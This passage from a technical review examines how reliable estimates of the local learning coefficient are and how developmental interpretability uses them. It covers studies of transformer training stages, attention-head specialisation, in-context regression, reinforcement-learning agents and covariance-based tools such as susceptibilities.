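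The formula for curved directions supports this reading. Twice the sum of the contributions has the same form as the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also pulls weights towards a fixed point. Carroll and colleagues note a resemblance to "expected sharpness", an older measure of how much the loss rises when random noise is added to the weights. For a network with thousands of slightly curved directions, a count of the directions that matter at a stated scale may be more informative than the exact λ, in which the slightest curvature counts as much as the steepest.

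But λ̂ then loses some of the properties that made λ attractive. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes neither the function nor λ, but if the incoming weights grow tenfold, the curvature along them falls by a factor of 100. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a direction among them that had h = 1 before the rescaling then contributes 0.12 to λ̂ instead of 0.48. Training can change weight sizes in this way, so λ̂ may change even when the function doesn't. Watanabe's results on free energy and generalisation also concern λ, and don't automatically apply to a finite-scale count.

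Interpreting the estimate as a finite-scale measurement can justify missing contributions from nearly flat directions, but not errors caused by a divergent chain or a noisy baseline. Slope is a borderline case because the estimate's response to it reflects a real property of the checkpoint, but calling that property complexity would be misleading.

### What a reader needs to know

To judge a published estimate, a reader needs the following information:

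- The values of nβ, γ, ε, the batch size, the number of chains, and the numbers of steps run and discarded. The update rule matters too, because Cai's step size is half of Carroll and colleagues' for the same move, and the pull in Carroll and colleagues' printed update is half as strong as their stated distribution implies.
- The baseline loss, the number of examples behind it, and the length of the full-data gradient at the checkpoint. With these, a reader can work out how much of the estimate could come from slope.
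- The number of chains that diverged, escaped or were left out of the average, and the number of negative estimates.
- Whether the settings stayed fixed across checkpoints, and if not, what changed and when.
- The results at several values of nβ, γ and chain length. If a reported rise or fall disappears when the chains run ten times longer, it depends on the scale of measurement, and the authors should say so.
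- The spread across separately trained networks. In the last of the three stretches that Elliott and colleagues measured, the estimates for 25 agents trained in the same way averaged 329, with a standard deviation of 85.

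## Do the interpretability findings survive these errors?

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Researchers compute λ̂ at many checkpoints and treat a change in its trend as a sign that structure is forming or reorganising. They also compute λ̂ for individual parts of a network to see when those parts take on different roles. Hardly any published conclusion requires the true value of λ. Dating a change requires only that the curve bends at the right time, and calling one solution more complex than another requires only that their estimates are in the right order.

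### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two networks. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression, in which each input is a series of numerical examples that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the next answer. The researchers smoothed the curve of λ̂ over training and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries. In the text model they found these:

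| Stage | Training steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | To predict each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and the use of position in the text |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | "Induction heads", which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |

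The researchers found no clear change in a fifth stage. The evidence for changes in the other four comes from measurements that don't use λ̂. For example, deleting the network's information about position made no difference to its predictions until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, and made them worse afterwards.

This conclusion depends only on when λ̂ changes, so it would hold even if every estimate were half the true λ. But the settings affect the timing too. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the tolerance for calling a curve level. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, later analysed the same training run with nβ = 30 instead of 23. On several datasets, the fall in λ̂ that marks LM3 now ran from step 5,500 to step 8,000,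 so the stage's start moved by half its original length. On others, the fall flattened out. They attribute these changes more to the new nβ than to the data.

LM3 is also the hardest stage to reproduce. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their training runs, but Wang and colleagues trained three more networks and reported that some runs had no LM3.

Slope is less of a problem here than in other studies. On a linear loss, the error in λ̂ is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Wang and colleagues used γ = 200, so a gradient of length 0.1 shifts the estimate by only −0.045, compared with −9 at γ = 1. The strong pull toward the starting point also lets the chain settle within a few dozen of its 200 steps. But a direction now needs a curvature of about 7 to make half its full contribution to λ̂, compared with 0.03 at γ = 1. Many weakly curved directions therefore hardly count, so the stages reflect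 changes in the number of fairly strongly curved directions, and the true λ may have changed at other times.

Hoogland and colleagues compared λ̂ with two older measures of curvature, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all the curvatures) and the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. In the regression model, these older measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. In the text model, Wang and colleagues found that the trace revealed the changes from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4, but not the change from LM2 to LM3.

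Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to degeneracy, which λ̂ reflects and the largest curvatures do not. A simpler possibility is that much of λ̂'s advantage comes from capping the contribution of each steep direction, which requires no unusual degeneracy. On a purely quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h far below the threshold adds about nβh/(2γ) to λ̂, so its contribution is proportional to h, as in the trace. A very steep direction adds at most ½ to λ̂ but can dominate the trace. Summing the capped contributions directly from the Hessian's eigenvalues would separate the two explanations.

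The match between stages and events could also be partly due to chance. The researchers set the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes, and with enough measures of a network, something will change in almost any stretch of training. Attention to previous tokens, for instance, rises through both LM3 and LM4. A stricter test would compare the real boundaries with randomly placed ones. In the regression model, two of the four boundaries are plainly visible in the loss, so λ̂ isn't needed to find them.

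### Attention heads with different histories

Wang and colleagues introduced two refined versions of the learning coefficient. The weight-refined version covers a single component, such as an attention head, with all other weights frozen. The data-refined version measures the loss on a dataset other than the training set. They applied both to the text model, which has two layers of eight heads.

To classify the heads without λ̂, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, two were induction heads, and the others had mostly memorised common phrases, which they call multigrams.

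They then grouped the heads by the shapes of their λ̂ curves. In the second layer, four clustering methods consistently separated the two induction heads from the other six. A random choice of two heads out of eight would pick this pair 1 time in 28. The groups in the first layer were less clear, and one multigram head was initially grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye because the standard scores for clusterings didn't work well with only eight curves. The same groups appeared in the new training runs, though a few heads were misclassified.

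The grouping works as long as heads with similar roles have similar errors, even if the λ̂ values are wrong and put the heads in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues also claim that heads with a low λ̂ follow simple rules and heads with a high λ̂ have memorised more. This stronger claim does depend on the order. They cannot guarantee the values but believe the order is right. Tests on linear networks give limited support for that belief, because most of those networks differed greatly in size, while these heads are all the same size.

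Differences in the scale of the weights could put the heads in a false order. A head's attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Doubling one matrix and halving the other can change λ̂ but not the function or λ, as with rescaled ReLU units. Two heads with equally complex roles could therefore receive different estimates.

Independent evidence supports the order in this case. In the second layer, heads with a higher final λ̂ had memorised more distinct phrases. The final order was also very close to the order from resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text and measures how much worse the model performs. This agreement makes the order more believable, but it also means that the final λ̂ adds little to ablation, which usually takes less computation. Wang and colleagues say that they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently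 from the final values alone.

The data-refined estimates gave more specific predictions. The two induction heads had nearly equal values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head matters more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. Its value on code also peaked several thousand steps after the other head's, and ablating each head showed a similar delay in this head's contribution to in-context learning.

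These estimates assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss on code. This is false even at the end of training, because the weights minimise the loss on the training mixture instead. The loss on code therefore still slopes at those weights, which lowers λ̂. This could account for the multigram heads' low values on code, but not for the induction head's high value.

The best evidence for λ̂ is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found with its help. They measured λ̂ for the heads on predictions made by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases. During LM3, the λ̂ of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall, although these heads still mattered for predicting phrases. They guessed that the second layer had started using these heads for harder patterns, such as nested brackets.

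To test this, they blocked only the input that one bracket-matching head receives from the first-layer multigram heads. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at about the predicted time. By the end of training, the same intervention had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. Even a biased λ̂ can be useful in this way, because the evidence comes mainly from the intervention.

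### Solutions that come and go

Carroll and colleagues studied a case where the order of λ values is central. They trained transformers on in-context regression with M hidden rules, varying M from 1 to 32,768, and also with unlimited rules. A network can solve the task by applying ridge regression, which works for any linear rule, or by memorising the M rules and inferring which one produced the examples.

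The trained networks approximated the memorising solution with up to 128 rules and ridge regression with 362 or more. Networks with 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their error on new rules fell until about step 2,600 for 16 rules and step 14,700 for 128, then rose. Panwar and colleagues had seen this pattern earlier. These findings come from the networks' predictions, so errors in λ̂ do not affect them.

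The explanation does depend on λ̂. Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades off loss against complexity, much as the free energy formula describes for Bayesian inference. This requires the memorising solution to have a higher λ than ridge regression at the values of M where networks switch. In their estimates, λ̂ for the memorising networks rose with M and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the M where switching begins.

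The sampling errors are most worrying on the small-M side of this crossing, because Carroll and colleagues report that the chains for the final networks with few rules had not fully converged. Such chains usually give values of λ̂ that are too low, so longer ones could raise the values for small M and move the crossing to a smaller M, or remove it. Estimating λ̂ for a whole training run took only about one TPU-hour, so running the chains ten times longer would be a practical check.

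The estimates during training fit the explanation only partly. For some values of M, λ̂ spiked near the turning point, as it should if a complex solution replaces a simple one. For larger M the spike was weak or absent, perhaps because λ̂ was falling in all the networks then. The theory also predicts that every network will eventually stop using ridge regression, but those with many rules never did. Predicting when a switch should happen would require the true λ values and a known relation between training steps and Bayesian sample size, which nobody has established.

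### Agents that look for cheese

Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. They predicted that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and tested this on their cheese-seeking agents. The cheese was often in the top-left corner of the 11 × 11 grid.

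The agents typically passed through three phases. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The researchers detected these phases from the probabilities of the agents' moves, without using λ̂.

| Phase | Mean λ̂ over 25 agents | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
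| Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The prediction depends on the order of λ̂ across phases and when it rises. Random error can't explain the order, because the gap of 203 between the last two phases has a standard error of about 19. The sampler is of the adaptive kind, which overestimated the learning coefficients of less degenerate solutions in the linear tests. This bias could exaggerate the increases, but the tests showed no errors large enough to create a fourfold rise.

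A change in scale is harder to rule out. With γ = 200 and nβ = 1,000, a direction with curvature 0.2 contributes half its maximum to λ̂. If regret becomes more sensitive to the weights as the policy improves, more directions exceed that curvature, and λ̂ can rise even if λ doesn't. Repeating the measurement at several values of nβ would show how much of the staircase depends on the choice of nβ.

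The researchers also chose the training settings for these 25 agents to maximize the number of runs with two transitions. With other settings, some or all agents skipped the middle phase. The averages therefore describe the phases when they occur but don't measure how often training passes through them.

The least secure finding is a slow fall in λ̂ late in the last phase of every run, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was finding simpler internal representations of the same policy. This may be right, but λ̂ could also have fallen because growing weights reduced the curvature. Since neither regret nor behaviour changed much, confirming their explanation would require looking inside the network.

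### A test with little to detect

A test from May 2026 gives the most direct evidence against using λ̂ to detect new structure. It used the toy model of superposition, a small network that must compress several features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the textbook case, the effective rank of the weight matrix (roughly, the number of dimensions it uses) stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00.

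Of 20 training runs with the same settings, only about a quarter showed this plateau and jump, and about a fifth stayed stuck in a worse solution. When a clean jump occurred, λ̂ was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. This result favours λ̂, and the transformer studies lack a comparison of this kind.

The test then used a setting in which the network keeps just two features and never goes through the transition. λ̂ should have stayed fairly steady there if it responded mainly to new structure, but it drifted about three times as much as in the usual setting. λ̂ also responded to the jump in rank rather than to the emergence of features, which happened long before the jump, around step 700. The conclusion was that λ̂ can confirm a change seen in other measures but can't track the formation of circuits by itself.

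The low share of clean jumps is a fact about training, not about λ̂, and a reason not to draw conclusions from one clean run. The drift is the more serious problem, though part of it may come from a difference in scale. Sparsity normally means the probability that a feature is zero, so features were active 70 per cent of the time in the setting with sparsity 0.3, which had no transition, and 30 per cent of the time in the setting with sparsity 0.7. This makes the main part of the loss, and its curvature, about 2.3 times larger in the setting without the transition. If the sampler settings were the same, weakly curved directions would contribute about 2.3 times as much to λ̂ there, and changes in their contributions would be magnified too. That could account for much of the threefold difference.

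The toy network is also far smaller than the transformers, and drift over a whole run isn't the same as a plateau in the curve. But the practical lesson holds even if scale explains everything, because a researcher who sees λ̂ drift in a new network doesn't know the cause. Hoogland and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one the test rejects. They say λ̂ can reveal a change even when researchers don't know what to look for, and that they must then work out what changed.

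That is an advantage over measures such as the accuracy on two-word phrases, which help only someone who already suspects that the network is learning two-word phrases. Independent measures confirm most of the stages in the text model and all three phases in the agents. λ̂ mainly adds a list of times and components worth examining, and producing that list can take considerable computation. Tracking the two-layer text model with 20 chains per checkpoint took about 200 GPU-hours, though later runs with fewer chains took about two TPU-hours each. The drift in the toy model suggests that false alarms could be common in the list.

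### Tools built on the same samples

Newer methods keep the sampler but replace the average loss with covariances. They rest on a simple identity. Let φ(w) be any quantity measured at the sampled weights, and suppose a small change in the data changes the loss from L to L + sΔ. As s moves away from zero, the average of φ under the local distribution changes at the rate

d/ds E[φ] = −nβ Cov(φ, Δ)

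Samples around one trained network are therefore enough to predict how the local distribution would respond to new data, with no retraining.

Baker and colleagues (2025) call such responses susceptibilities, which measure how one component of a network responds to a shift in the data, such as more computer code. Elliott and colleagues describe them as the change in a weight-refined learning coefficient when the data distribution changes slightly. Kreer and colleagues (2025) use the identity for Bayesian influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects the prediction on another. The loss kernel is a table of the covariance between the losses on every pair of examples. Two examples have a high covariance if the same weight changes help or harm both.

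These tools avoid some of the problems of λ̂. They don't subtract the loss at the trained weights, so an error in that baseline has no effect. Slope also matters less, because on a linear loss it moves the centre of the sampled distribution without changing its spread.

They are more exposed to slow mixing, however. Near a minimum with a quadratic loss, the covariance between two examples' losses is approximately

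Σ aᵢbᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the slopes of the two examples' losses in that direction. Flat directions add little to λ̂, but here they can dominate, because the weights vary most along them.

With the settings Carroll and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the variance of the weights should eventually reach 3.2 in a direction with h = 0.01, but only 0.003 in one with h = 10. After 4,000 steps from the trained weights, the variance in the flatter direction is only 0.19, so a chain of this length would miss 94 per cent of that direction's contribution to the covariance. A larger γ makes the chain settle sooner, but it does so by limiting movement in the flat directions, so the choice of γ partly determines which examples appear related.

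Covariances also need many independent samples. With an effective sample size of 100, the estimated correlation between two unrelated examples has a random error of about 0.1, enough to hide most weak relationships. A kernel for 10,000 examples computed from 1,000 samples has rank at most 999, so it must lose much of the fine detail.

The three tools have passed different kinds of tests. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities separate induction heads from multigram heads in a transformer with 3 million weights. This agrees with the refined learning coefficients, but both methods rely on local SGLD samples and can share their errors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The loss kernel separated inputs by task in an artificial problem where the right grouping was known. On photographs, its groups resembled the categories in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words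 by meaning. That is encouraging, but similar-looking photographs often belong to similar categories, so simpler measures of similarity might produce some of the same structure.

Bayesian influence functions have been tested the hardest. Kreer and colleagues compared the method's predictions with the results of retraining networks on altered data, and found them competitive with those of the best existing methods. Retraining provides an answer that doesn't depend on the sampler, and no such answer is available for the λ̂ of a real transformer. Susceptibilities could be tested in a similar way through "patterning", a technique from Wang and Murfet (2026) that Elliott and colleagues point to. It uses susceptibilities to choose changes in the training data that should promote a desired behaviour. If networks trained on the altered data change as predicted, the samples contain useful information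 about training, even if the sampler has not measured the neighbourhood exactly.
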